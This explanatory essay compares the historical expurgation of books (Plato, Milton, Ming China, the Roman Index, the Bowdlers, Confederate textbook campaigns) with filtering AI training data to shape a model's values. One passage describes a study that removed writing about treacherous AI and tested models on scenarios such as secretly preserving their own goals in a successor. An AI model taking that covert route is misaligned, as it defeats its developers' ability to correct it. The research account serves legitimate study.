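# What the history of expurgated books teaches about filtering AI training data for values

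## What is expurgation, and how is training data filtered?

Expurgation is the removal of passages from a work while the rest stays in circulation. Rulers, churches, editors, school boards and librarians have practised it for centuries, usually to reduce the harm a text might do to readers, and sometimes in the hope of making them better people. In recent years, developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun doing something similar on a far larger scale. A model acquires its abilities from a corpus, the body of text it is trained on, and developers remove a great deal of text from the corpus before training begins. Most of what they remove is junk, but some is text they fear would give the model bad habits or bad values. Removing it raises an old question about expurgation, which is whether taking text away changes what a reader or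 a model is disposed to do, or only what it knows.

### Expurgation and its neighbours

Expurgation removes the passages an editor objects to and keeps the rest of the work. Thomas Bowdler, better known for the *Family Shakespeare*, expurgated Edward Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* in an edition that appeared in 1826 "with the omission of all passages of an irreligious or immoral tendency". A ban takes the whole work away. On 1 June 1599, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London sent Stationers' Hall in London a list of satires, epigrams and other books to be burned. A library that declines to stock a book does something milder, since readers can still get it elsewhere. The public library of Concord, Massachusetts, did this in 1885 with Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Substitution replaces part of the text with new text, as in some recent editions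 of *Huckleberry Finn* that print "slave" where Twain wrote a racial slur.

Librarians have not always distinguished cutting a passage from replacing it. The American Library Association's *Expurgation of Library Materials* (1973) condemned cuts as censorship, including cuts meant to protect minors. In a later summary of its policies, the association also counted alteration and editing as expurgation, which would include substitution, and in June 2025 it retitled the policy *Censorship by Altering Library Resources*. This broad sense works well enough for libraries but not for judging effects. If pupils change after a school replaces one passage with another, the change may come from the passage they lost or from the one they gained.

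### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model is given a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text. It is not yet an assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

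Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller amount of selected text, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked answers. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to a reported OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. Some researchers call the stage annealing. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers give it example conversations to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers to tell apart, and tasks with a numerical reward for success.

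The stages of training use very different amounts of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens, midtraining at 150 billion and post-training at 45 billion, so pretraining supplies about 97% of the text and post-training less than 1%. Token counts can understate post-training, however. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that made over 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reward-based training and generated the text of those attempts itself.

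Most removal happens before pretraining. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents. They discarded pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. Developers who want to remove a topic have good reason to filter the midtraining text too, because a small, carefully chosen collection could bring back what the first filter took out. They can also filter post-training text, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists cleaning such data among the uses of classifiers.

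### Three kinds of filter

A blocklist is a list of words or sites, and the filter removes whatever matches it, usually without regard to context. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then searched the training corpus for documents containing at least two of those terms. These made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents, and the strictest version of the experiment removed all of them. String matching is still used because it takes very little compute.

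A classifier filter is a small model that scores each page of text and removes those scoring above a chosen threshold. It is trained on examples labelled as wanted or unwanted. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents. In one version of their experiment, they ran it only on the midtraining pages that the blocklist had flagged, which cut the share of midtraining documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

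O'Brien and colleagues used both methods to keep or drop whole pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered single tokens, because a model can learn an ability from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from French phrases scattered through English pages. Their classifier scores every token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Flagged tokens are then handled in one of two ways. Under loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but is not trained to predict it. Under removal, a blank placeholder replaces the token. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens could weaken a model's grasp of medical text as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage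 to its grasp of biology.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a developer wants to remove text that approves of violence against people, and the corpus has three pages:

- A health leaflet: "Antibiotics kill bacteria. They do nothing against a cold."
- A gardening post: "Prune roses in late winter and feed them in spring. Anyone whose dog digs them up deserves a beating."
- A forum post: "The people across the river are vermin, and it is right to kill them."

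The blocklist contains one word, "kill". The classifier scores the pages 0.02, 0.35 and 0.97, and the developer has set the threshold at 0.5.

| Page | Blocklist | Classifier filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health leaflet | Removes the page | Keeps the page | Keeps every word |
| Gardening post | Keeps the page | Keeps the page | Removes the last sentence |
| Forum post | Removes the page | Removes the page | Removes nearly every word |

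Losing the leaflet is an example of over-removal, which means removing text that the filter's makers, or reasonable readers, would have kept. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.3 would catch the beating but also remove the advice on roses. Running the blocklist first and the classifier second would keep the leaflet, but the gardening post would never reach the classifier because it lacks the blocked word.

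The token filter does best here partly because the example suits it. Medical text has its own vocabulary, but approval of cruelty is expressed in words, like those in the forum post, that also appear in court reports, novels and histories of massacre. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about toxic language, whose tokens a model will have seen in other contexts. Their success with medicine is therefore weak evidence that anyone could remove a bad attitude from a corpus word by word.

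Of the three, token filtering is also the closest to what Bowdler did to Gibbon. For a single page, a blocklist or a document classifier works more like a library's refusal to stock a book, but either one expurgates the corpus as a whole, since the rest stays in use. Training runs have a fixed length, so developers usually replace what they remove. O'Brien and colleagues used science pages that their classifier had cleared, and other teams repeat text they already have.

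### What the filters are for

Developers filter training data to improve text quality, keep out dangerous knowledge, and influence values. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same tools serve all three.

Quality filtering removes the most. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and ran seven of the filters on samples of web pages, counting the mentions of named people that each removed. The word list behind the C4 corpus removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the group of people, and classifiers for toxic language removed under 1%. Filters that keep only pages resembling Wikipedia or popular web links removed between 11% and 45%. A quality rule can work badly on text it was not written for. Reflection AI calculated that a standard set of such rules would have discarded 80% to 88% of the web text on mathematics, code and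 science that it chose to keep.

Developers also use quality scores for upsampling, which means adding or repeating text of a chosen kind so that it makes up more of the corpus. One scheme that Ettinger and colleagues illustrate removes the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times.

The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues is an example of filtering for dangerous knowledge, because they wanted a model that could not answer certain questions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead wanted to change how a model behaves. They suspected that a model learns from stories and articles about treacherous machines how an AI is expected to behave, and then behaves that way. So they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, while trying to preserve basic knowledge of the subject. The blocklist flagged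 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. This report is about filtering for values, and uses filtering for dangerous knowledge as a comparison.

### Dispositions and knowledge gaps

A disposition is a stable tendency to choose or judge in a certain way across situations. A knowledge gap is something a reader or model does not know because somebody removed the text that would have taught it. Researchers who test AI systems often call a disposition a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from capability, which is what it can do.

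Gaps are the easier of the two to measure. Examiners give pupils a test and compare those who had the text with those who did not, and researchers do the same with models. O'Brien and colleagues used four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, on which blind guessing scores about 25%. Rathi and Radford used questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. A test-taker can sometimes spot the right option without knowing the subject, so the results need careful interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues made a subset of their questions to guard against such shortcuts.

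Psychologists study people's dispositions through surveys, choices made under controlled conditions, and later behaviour. Romero and colleagues draw on all three. Their sources include a scheme of ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz tested across twenty countries, experiments in which people choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or wait for a better reward. Later researchers have disputed what the marshmallow test shows. Surveys have a more obvious weakness, since a pupil who has learned which answer the school approves of can give it without believing it.

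Researchers usually test models with scenarios that force a choice. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 of them with the help of a language model. In one, the model must design its own successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly preserve its own. Each question offers one acceptable action and one tempting but bad one. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options so that a bias toward answering "A" isn't mistaken for a moral preference. The questions measure how the model predicts an AI assistant would act in a single reply with nothing at stake.

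A wrong choice may also come from confusion. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, complain that common tests mix up propensity with capability. Their remedy is to ask easy questions, with a third option that no competent system would choose whatever its leanings, and to model the answers differently from exam results. In an exam, more ability never hurts. With a tendency such as caution, both too little and too much can spoil a decision. They therefore give each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and take the chance of a good answer from a system with propensity *θ* to be

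P(good answer) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, *a* sets how steeply it climbs, and *A* scales the peak to 1. The result is a hill. Suppose a system has an irrational liking for red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking will. From the pattern of failures the researchers estimate *θ*.

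The method still depends on someone judging those limits. Romero and colleagues extended it to 28 propensities and had a language model re-rate 8,374 of the generated questions. The model's ratings matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%, on a scale of only seven steps. That is accurate enough to detect large shifts in a model's tendencies, but not small ones.

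Removing knowledge and changing a disposition are separate effects, and either can occur without the other. A reader brought up on Bowdler's Gibbon might never learn what Gibbon thought of the early Church and still lose his faith for other reasons. A doctor knows many ways to poison a patient but has no wish to use them. Rathi and Radford's models clearly show a gap in knowledge without a change of disposition. Trained on data with medical text filtered out, they still answered medical questions, sometimes in fluent but false sentences. One attributed dry lips to cancer or heart disease. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when someone supplied it in the prompt. Ordinary refusal training has the opposite effect, since a model learns to turn down a request but keeps the knowledge, which a determined user can often extract.

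O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that a filter has a fair chance of finding the text that teaches a scientific fact, because the fact is precise and only a small share of the corpus teaches it. They suggest that tendencies such as rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, need no precise knowledge, and that a model could learn them from many kinds of text. Knowledge and tendencies are not completely separate, though, since nobody can favour a doctrine they have never heard of. A filter broad enough to remove every mention of a doctrine would leave the model with neither knowledge of it nor a disposition to favour it, and it would be hard to tell from the model's answers which absence explained them.

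## Why would removing text change what a reader values?

People who expurgated books have usually assumed that removing text can affect a reader's character as well as their knowledge. Two old texts argue for and against that assumption, and two lines of psychological research from the 1960s bear on parts of it. All of this concerns human readers, and language models differ from them in several ways, some of which should make removal more effective and some less.

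### Plato on stories and imitation

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates plans the schooling of the guardians, the soldiers of an imaginary city. He claims that a young mind takes whatever impression an adult stamps on it, and that opinions formed so early are almost impossible to remove. He adds that children cannot tell allegory from fact, so a hidden moral does not make a shocking story safe. He would therefore have the city's founders vet the storytellers, and have mothers and nurses tell only the approved tales.

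Socrates thinks bad stories do harm in several ways. Some give people an excuse for acting badly. Hesiod told how the god Cronos took revenge on his father, and a young man who had heard the story could punish his own father without limit and say he was only copying the greatest of the gods. Other passages train a feeling. Homer's descriptions of the underworld make people shudder, and Socrates fears that guardians who get used to shuddering will go soft. He cuts the lines in which the dead Achilles says he would rather be a poor farmer's serf than king of all the dead. He admits that they are good poetry, and thinks this makes them worse for soldiers.

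He then turns to performance. A boy who recites one of Homer's speeches speaks for a time as the character. If such imitation continues from youth, it becomes a habit of body, speech and thought. The guardians may therefore play brave and sober men but never cowards or drunkards, "lest from the imitation they imbibe the reality". They must still know about mad and wicked people, but must not act like them. Plato thus separates knowledge from disposition, and hopes to shape the guardians' disposition without taking away their knowledge.

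Much of Socrates' programme in Plato's Republic replaces old stories with new ones. Poets must say that God causes only good things, and elders must tell children that no citizen has ever quarrelled with another. Truth is not his test for what to remove, since he would suppress the story of Cronos even if it were true. At most, he would let a very few people hear it, sworn to secrecy, after they had sacrificed a huge animal that hardly anyone could obtain.

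### Milton on untested virtue

In June 1643 the English Parliament ordered that no book be printed without an official's approval. The poet John Milton protested against the order in *Areopagitica*, which he wrote as a speech to Parliament. He published it in November 1644, according to *Milton and Freedom of Speech* (Jebb, 1918). Milton still accepted that the authorities might punish a harmful book after it appeared.

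John Milton's central argument in *Areopagitica* is that people in this world know good only by knowing evil. Someone who has never met vice has not rejected it, and has "but a blank virtue, not a pure". His example is Guyon, a knight in Edmund Spenser's *Faerie Queene*, whom Spenser sends through the cave of Mammon "that he might see and know, and yet abstain".

Milton's argument is partly about what virtue means. If virtue lies in choosing, a person who behaves well only because nothing bad was available deserves no credit, and no experiment could show otherwise. A school board or an AI developer may not care about credit, only about whether the pupil or model behaves well when tempted. Milton also makes claims about that, which evidence could support or refute.

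Milton argues in *Areopagitica* that removing the object of a desire does not remove the desire, since a covetous man who loses his treasure is still covetous. He says people learn bad manners in a thousand ways without books, and he compares the censor to a man who shuts his park gate to keep the crows in. He adds that banning a book gives it a reputation for truth, and that a belief nobody challenges grows weak, because faith "thrives by exercise". As evidence he cites Italy and Spain, which he thinks censorship has made no more honest or chaste. He offers no measure of honesty or chastity, and those countries differed from England in much besides censorship.

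One of Milton's own examples weakens his case, because the Dutch theologian Arminius set out to refute an anonymous tract and was persuaded by it. Milton accepts that risk for mature readers. He allows that adults may urge children to leave some books alone, though he doubts that any licensing could force them to. Plato was writing mainly about children, so he and Milton disagree less than their conclusions suggest, although Plato would also forbid adults to hear that God causes evil.

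### Inoculation

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, the psychologist William McGuire (1961) tested an idea close to Milton's claim about exercise. He reasoned that people avoid arguments against what they believe, so they hold some beliefs with great confidence but no defences, like a person raised in a germ-free environment. A weak dose of the opposing argument, together with its refutation, should then act as a vaccine.

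He tried this on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four pieces of health advice that students hardly ever questioned, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. The students read messages of about 600 words under the pretence of a test of analytic thinking. Some messages supported the advice, some raised two objections and refuted them, and some attacked the advice. The students then marked their agreement on a scale from 1 to 15. These are the averages when the preparation came before the attack:

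| Preparation | No attack | Attack using the refuted objections | Attack using new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The students who read only supporting arguments are the nearest match to readers of an expurgated book. They were the most confident group before the attack, but afterward they were barely more confident than students who had no preparation. Refuting an objection protected the belief almost completely against that objection, but not at all against a new one. In two earlier studies, where the attack came two days or a week later, refutation had also protected against new objections. McGuire suggested that people need time to find arguments of their own.

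These results don't support leaving a bad passage in without a reply. Students who saw an attack with no refutation lost 2.5 points. A refutation worked about as well after the attack as before it. If anything, the experiment favours a book that prints the passage with a good note beneath it. But agreement with health advice, measured within the same two-hour session, is very different from character, and McGuire warned that the results might differ for beliefs people already know to be controversial.

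### Reactance

Milton's remark that a ban gives a book a reputation anticipates another line of research. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who lose a freedom, or think they may lose it, feel an urge to get it back, which he called reactance. *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* describes an early experiment in which Brehm and his colleague Sensenig had people make a series of choices between two options. A note, supposedly from another person, told them which option to pick. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites this work among repeated findings that an option becomes more attractive when someone threatens it or takes it away.

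The effect can persist after the restriction ends. *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* reports two experiments with 96 German pupils aged 15 to 17. The pupils could choose one of four records as a present until two became unavailable, which changed how attractive they found the records. The change disappeared if the pupils got their full choice back at once, but part of it remained if they had to wait.

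In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) used speeches, which are closer to ideas than records are. They told students at the University of North Carolina to expect a recorded speech, then told most of them that a group had objected and they could not hear it. The speech was to argue either for mixed dormitories, which students generally favoured, or for keeping police off campuses, which they generally opposed. The censor was either the YM-YWCA, a campus group students liked, or the John Birch Society, a political group they disliked. Some students also heard that the censor had just spent two years studying the subject.

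Students who could no longer hear a speech usually wanted to hear it more than students who still expected to, and they moved towards its position without hearing it. On a 21-point scale where 21 meant disagreement, students who knew of no censorship averaged 16.44 on the police question. Three of the four groups who could no longer hear that speech averaged between 10.95 and 12.42. The fourth group, who believed that the YM-YWCA had censored it after a two-year study, stayed near the starting point, at 17.52, and became less interested in hearing it. A trusted and apparently expert censor could therefore succeed, at least when cutting something the audience already disliked.

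Worchel and colleagues also describe a 1973 experiment in which the experimenter overruled the censor and promised to play the speech. Students then moved away from the speech's position if they liked the censor and towards it if they didn't. They seem to have treated the censorship as advice once they had their freedom back.

All these effects depend on people knowing that they have lost something, so a reader of an edition that hides its cuts has nothing to react against. Schumpe and Leander add that reactance is stronger just before a restriction than once it is in force, and that after more than fifty years of research, psychologists still don't agree on what causes it.

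### What each account predicts

In one of the lines that Socrates rejects from the *Iliad*, Achilles calls his commander, Agamemnon, a drunkard with the eyes of a dog and the heart of a deer. Suppose a young soldier learns Homer from an edition without that line.

If Plato is right, a soldier whose copy leaves out a hero's insult to his commander will be less likely to insult his own officers, because he has no hero's example to copy or cite. If Milton and McGuire are right, he will obey until somebody gives him a clever argument for mutiny, which he will not be ready to answer. Reactance theory predicts no effect unless he finds out that the line was removed, in which case he will want to read it and may come to agree with it more. The removal may also change nothing, because he hears his friends curse the officers every evening.

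Plato's and Milton's predictions can both be right about the same soldier, because the cut would seem to have worked in peacetime and to have failed during a mutiny. The students who read only supporting arguments about their health showed the same pattern. To test removal fairly, researchers therefore have to put readers under some pressure as well as ask them ordinary questions, and record whether they knew about the cut.

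### How a language model differs from a human reader

There are at least four reasons to expect a model to respond differently from a person. Only experiments on models trained with filtered text can show whether these arguments hold.

Removing text should affect a model's values more than a person's, because a model has no family, friends or life outside its training. Milton thought that censoring poems made sense only in a city like Plato's, which also regulated music, dancing and much else, because anywhere else those other influences would remain uncontrolled. A child who never reads about cruelty will still see some in the playground. A model that learns from text alone has only its corpus to learn from, and a developer can filter all of it.

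But the text left after filtering may still teach a model the tendency the filter was meant to remove, if O'Brien and colleagues are right that a model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text. A model also has to learn kindness from text, whereas a child can learn it from other people as well. Milton believed that sin and virtue share the same matter, so removing one removes the other. If stories of cruelty also teach a model why people condemn it, filtering them out could make the model easier to talk into cruelty.

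A model in pretraining does not seek out forbidden books either, because it receives the text its developers chose and nothing in the process gives it a reason to look for more. Reactance should therefore play little part, which removes one way a filter could backfire. This changes somewhat after training, because a model with web search can retrieve the filtered text and a user can paste it in. The training data may also include writing by people who longed for banned books, and a model could reproduce that longing in its answers without having anything like the urge Brehm described.

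A model may learn how to behave almost entirely from its corpus, because pretraining is a kind of imitation. To predict the next word of a speech, the model has to continue as the speaker would, whether the speaker is a saint or a murderer. Plato wanted to keep his guardians from this sort of practice. In his ideal city, a performer who could imitate anything would be crowned with wool and sent elsewhere. A newly pretrained model resembles that performer. If imitation does become second nature, removing bad characters should change a model more than it changes a child, who hears many stories but acts out only a few.

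But a model that imitates everyone has practised honesty as well as fraud. It may have learned only which sort of person says what, which is knowledge rather than a disposition. In that case, the most important passages would be those that indicate which role is the model's own. Tice and colleagues reasoned similarly, and removed discussion of AI rather than of wickedness in general.

Post-training also corrects a model's answers more directly than most schooling corrects a pupil's. It could produce the behaviour developers want whether or not they had filtered the corpus, so the filter is less likely to have a lasting effect. Plato claimed that the earliest opinions are almost indelible, and if that held for models, a lasting effect would be more likely.

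Post-training could also supply refutations of the kind McGuire used, by pairing bad arguments with good answers. In his experiment the answer worked even when it came after the attack, so a developer might filter the corpus first and introduce the bad arguments later, under supervision. The developer would have to guess which arguments the model would encounter, because a refutation alone did not protect the students against objections it had not covered.

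## Who decided what to cut from books, and by what rule?

In Plato's imaginary city, the founders choose which stories children will hear. In real societies, the people choosing have included a scholar working for a Chinese emperor, committees of cardinals, an English brother and sister, and descendants of Confederate soldiers. Librarians make similar choices when they decide what to buy. These people differed in what they considered harmful, how much they removed at a time, and how easily an outsider could see what they had done.

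### A classic cut to suit an emperor

The *Mencius* records the conversations of a Confucian philosopher who advised the rulers of rival Chinese states. By the fourteenth century, candidates studied it for the civil examinations, which led to official careers. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, disliked its view of rulers. He particularly objected to passage 4B3, in which Mencius warns a king that subjects return the treatment they get. If a ruler regards them as his hands and feet, they regard him as their belly and heart. If he treats them like dirt, they come to see him as "a robber and enemy", in the translation Fuehrer gives in *State Power and the Confucian Classics*.

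In 1390 the emperor ordered Liu Sanwu, an elderly scholar he trusted, to remove the objectionable material from the *Mencius*. Liu finished in 1394. His version, the *Mengzi jiewen* or "excerpts from the *Mencius*", kept 172 of the 260 sections in the standard edition and cut 88. Liu counted 85 deletions, and many later writers repeated his figure.

He deleted whole sections and left the wording of the others alone. At about the same time he was working on another classic, the *Book of Documents*, where he revised more than sixty passages of the commentary and did not touch the text itself. Chinese rulers usually adjusted the classics in that way, by changing the official interpretation. With the *Mencius*, Fuehrer argues, the emperor and Liu thought that no interpretation could make the central passages acceptable. The deleted sections fall into five groups:

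- the people as the source of political authority, ranking above both the state and the ruler, whose duty is to look after them
- the ideal relationship between a ruler and his subjects
- the conditions under which it is right to dethrone a ruler
- the intellectual independence of educated men
- the case against war between the states

In his preface, Liu argued that advice for an age of many competing lords no longer applied, because one emperor now ruled everyone. He also found Mencius impractical. In the opening section, a king threatened by powerful neighbours asks Mencius a question, and Mencius talks about humaneness and duty. Liu agreed with the principles but complained that Mencius had not answered the question. He cut that section and the next, so the expurgated book begins with the third.

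The emperor worried about disobedience, and he thought Mencius's teaching caused unrest and made officials argumentative. Early in his reign he had sounded more like Mencius, comparing the people to water and the ruler to a boat.

From 1394 the Imperial Academy made Liu's version the standard for the examinations, and Liu announced that examiners would set no questions on the deleted sections. The emperor let the full text stay in circulation, whereas other censors had made owning an uncut text a crime. Candidates could still read the missing third, but they had lost a reason to study it. If the emperor hoped for more deferential officials, he was relying on ambitious young men to spend their time memorising what would be examined. The fifteenth-century writer Huang Yu reported that some examinations left out the *Mencius* altogether, which Fuehrer takes as a sign that leading scholars were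 reluctant to carry out the policy.

The emperor died in 1398. One of his sons, Zhu Di, later took the throne and restored the full text. Liu's version served as the examination standard until 1411, and the official collection of commentaries of 1415 contains the complete *Mencius*.

Some later scholars doubted the whole story. Zhu Yizun (1629–1709) distrusted the accounts of the censorship because he thought the records unreliable, and he had never seen a copy of Liu's book, which was extremely rare by then. At least one copy survives, with Liu's preface, so the doubts now mainly concern the anecdotes around it. In one, the emperor expelled Mencius's tablet from the temple of Confucius in about 1372 and backed down after a bad omen. The chroniclers also disagree about whether the emperor's anger at passage 4B3 led to Liu's edition or to an earlier expurgated version, of which no copy has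 been found.

### The Roman Index

Liu had one book to cut, but after the invention of printing and the Reformation, the Catholic Church was trying to judge books from all over Europe. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, and it was so severe that the Church softened it within months. A commission from the Council of Trent, the assembly of bishops that set Catholic policy against Protestantism, then drew up a milder Index, which was published in 1564 with ten general rules.

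This Index sorted its bans into three classes: all books by 610 authors, particular books by another 69, and 297 anonymous titles. Its compilers explained none of the entries. The counts come from the Bridwell Library's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*. The library's *Three Classes of Prohibited Books* describes the layout, which lasted about a century.

The second rule in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's English text of *Council of Trent* banned all books by leading heretics such as Luther and Calvin because of who wrote them. A web filter that discards every page from a listed site without examining it works similarly. Books by lesser heretics were allowed if they did not deal with religion and theologians had approved them.

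Other books could circulate once they were corrected. The eighth rule covered books whose main contents were good but which contained stray passages of heresy, irreligion, divination or superstition. Catholic theologians could remove these passages and leave the rest, which is expurgation in the strict sense. The fifth rule allowed the same for dictionaries, concordances and other reference works that heretics had compiled mostly from other people's words. Later editions of the Index mark such books *donec corrigatur*, "until corrected", including Copernicus's work on the motion of the earth.

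The rules also varied with the reader. Obscene books were forbidden on the grounds that they easily corrupt morals. Adults could still read ancient pagan ones for their style, but nobody could read them to children. A Catholic who wanted a Bible in the local language needed written permission from a bishop or inquisitor, who had to judge whether reading it would strengthen that person's faith or do harm. The penalty for reading a heretic's book was immediate excommunication.

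In 1571 Pope Pius V set up a committee of cardinals, the Congregation of the Index, which issued about 80% of the bans on individual books. The Roman Inquisition issued most of the others. In *The Roman Index of Forbidden Books* (1909), the Jesuit Francis Betten described how the Congregation worked in his time. He was defending the Index to Catholic readers, so his account shows the procedure as the Church intended it. The Congregation had seven to ten cardinals and about thirty consultors, who were learned priests and bishops and did most of the reading.

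Usually somebody first had to report a book. The secretary decided whether it was worth examining, and a consultor then read it and listed its objectionable passages and its merits. Other consultors checked his report against the book and said whether a ban was likely to have a good effect, which was worth asking because a ban might make people want the book. The consultors then met and gave their opinions, starting with the one who had written the report and continuing with the others from youngest to oldest. At least ten days later, the cardinals voted to condemn the book, dismiss the case, postpone it, or forbid the book until its author amended it. The pope had to authorise the decree.

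Pope Benedict XIV had set out much of this in 1753. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Index of Prohibited Books*, his rules meant that the Congregation could not normally ban a Catholic author's book on one reader's report alone. A second reader received the first reader's report without his name. If they disagreed, a third read the book and both reports, also without the earlier readers' names.

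Betten argued that an author had no claim to defend his book, because readers would have only the printed words and could not ask him what he meant. The rules of 1753 were a little more generous. When a corrected edition was possible, the Congregation was to hear the author if it could, or appoint a consultor to defend the book. The secretary could also explain the objections to an author who asked. If the author agreed to make the changes and few copies had been sold, the Congregation did not publish the ban.

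Everyone involved swore to keep the proceedings secret. Betten thought secrecy let consultors speak freely and protected the author's reputation. It also hid who had made the case against a book. The University of Münster's *Prosopographie von Römischer Inquisition und Indexkongregation 1814-1917*, published in 2005, contains about 800 entries on people who took part in the decisions, including many previously unidentified censors.

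Even with careful reading of each book, the list as a whole was not systematic, because the Congregation mainly judged books that people had complained about. Putnam (1907), in *The censorship of the Church of Rome*, called the choice of Protestant titles haphazard. The list left out Arminius, the Dutch theologian whom Milton mentioned, and other leading Dutch writers, but included obscure ones whose books were in Latin. An English book arguing that the moon is inhabited, first printed in 1638, was added to the list in 1703 because of a French translation. In the Low Countries, rival groups of Catholics asked Rome to ban each other's books, and Rome often agreed to both requests. Betten accepted that the list was unsystematic but saw no fault in that, since the general rules already covered the worst books. In 1908 Pope Pius X nevertheless told the Congregation to start looking for dangerous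 books itself.

### The Bowdlers' Shakespeare

Thomas Bowdler gave his name to the verb "bowdlerize", but his sister Henrietta Maria, known as Harriet, edited the first *Family Shakespeare*, a collection of twenty plays published without an editor's name in 1807. The complete edition of 1818 credited only Thomas, according to the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Bowdlerize*. Harriet probably stayed anonymous because a respectable woman could not admit in print that she understood the jokes she was removing.

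The idea came from their father, who read Shakespeare aloud to the family in the evenings. The children learned only later that he had been skipping and altering lines as he read. They made their edition for households where the father could not do this. Unlike his listeners, people who bought the book knew from the preface that the text had been cut.

Harriet Bowdler's rule for *The Family Shakespeare* was to remove whatever could give "just offence" to a religious and virtuous reader. She cut about 10% of the text, mostly sexual passages and some Catholic references that might trouble Protestants. She also dropped scenes she found trivial or dull, though her rule did not cover them. Her brother Thomas restored those scenes when he took over, and extended the edition to 36 plays in ten volumes. On the title page he promised that he had added nothing and left out only words unfit to be read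 aloud in a family.

A few lines show how this worked:

| Speaker | Shakespeare | *Family Shakespeare* |
|---|---|---|
| Iago, in *Othello* | "an old black ram is tupping your white ewe" | Nothing |
| Iago, in *Othello* | "your daughter and the Moor are now making the beast with two backs" | "Your daughter and the Moor are now together" |
| Mercutio, in *Romeo and Juliet* | "the bawdy hand of the dial is now upon the prick of noon" | "the hand of the dial is now upon the point of noon" |

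Thomas did not quite keep his promise to add nothing, since he replaced "prick" with "point" and, in *Hamlet*, "For God's love" with "For Heaven's love". Changes this small removed much less than Liu's deletions did. A child reading the family version misses the joke in Mercutio's line but still learns that it is noon, and still learns from Iago's line that Desdemona has gone to Othello.

Some plays were hard to cut this way. The plot of *Othello* depends on accusations of adultery, and Thomas decided that removing them all would destroy the tragedy. He kept more than he liked because he thought the play a strong warning against adultery, and he advised families who were still uneasy to move it from the parlour to the cabinet. He found *Measure for Measure* so hard to revise that in 1818 he printed a version the actor John Philip Kemble had prepared for the stage. He published his own revision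 in 1820.

### A measuring rod for schoolbooks

A family that disliked the Bowdlers' Shakespeare could buy another edition, but pupils in the American South had little say over their history books. By about 1910, most southern states had a commission to prescribe or oversee the books used in all public schools, according to Civil War Memory's *Long-Legged Yankee Lies* (2009), which summarises an essay by the historian James McPherson. Anyone who could influence a commission could therefore influence the schoolbooks of a whole state.

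The United Confederate Veterans set out to do this, as did the United Daughters of the Confederacy, a women's organisation founded in 1894 to honour the Confederate side in the American Civil War. According to Karen Cox's *Dixie's Daughters*, the women usually led the campaign after 1900. They spoke of wanting "impartial" history, but they also hoped that white children would grow into "living monuments" to the Confederacy and defend its principles, which Cox identifies as states' rights and white supremacy.

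Mildred Rutherford of Athens, Georgia, had been the Daughters' official historian from 1911 to 1916. At the veterans' request she wrote a short guide for the committees that chose schoolbooks, and a committee of the veterans approved it after their reunion in October 1919. Rutherford (1919), in *A measuring rod to test text books, and reference books in schools*, told readers to reject any book that

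- treated the Constitution as anything other than a compact between sovereign states
- called Confederate soldiers traitors or rebels
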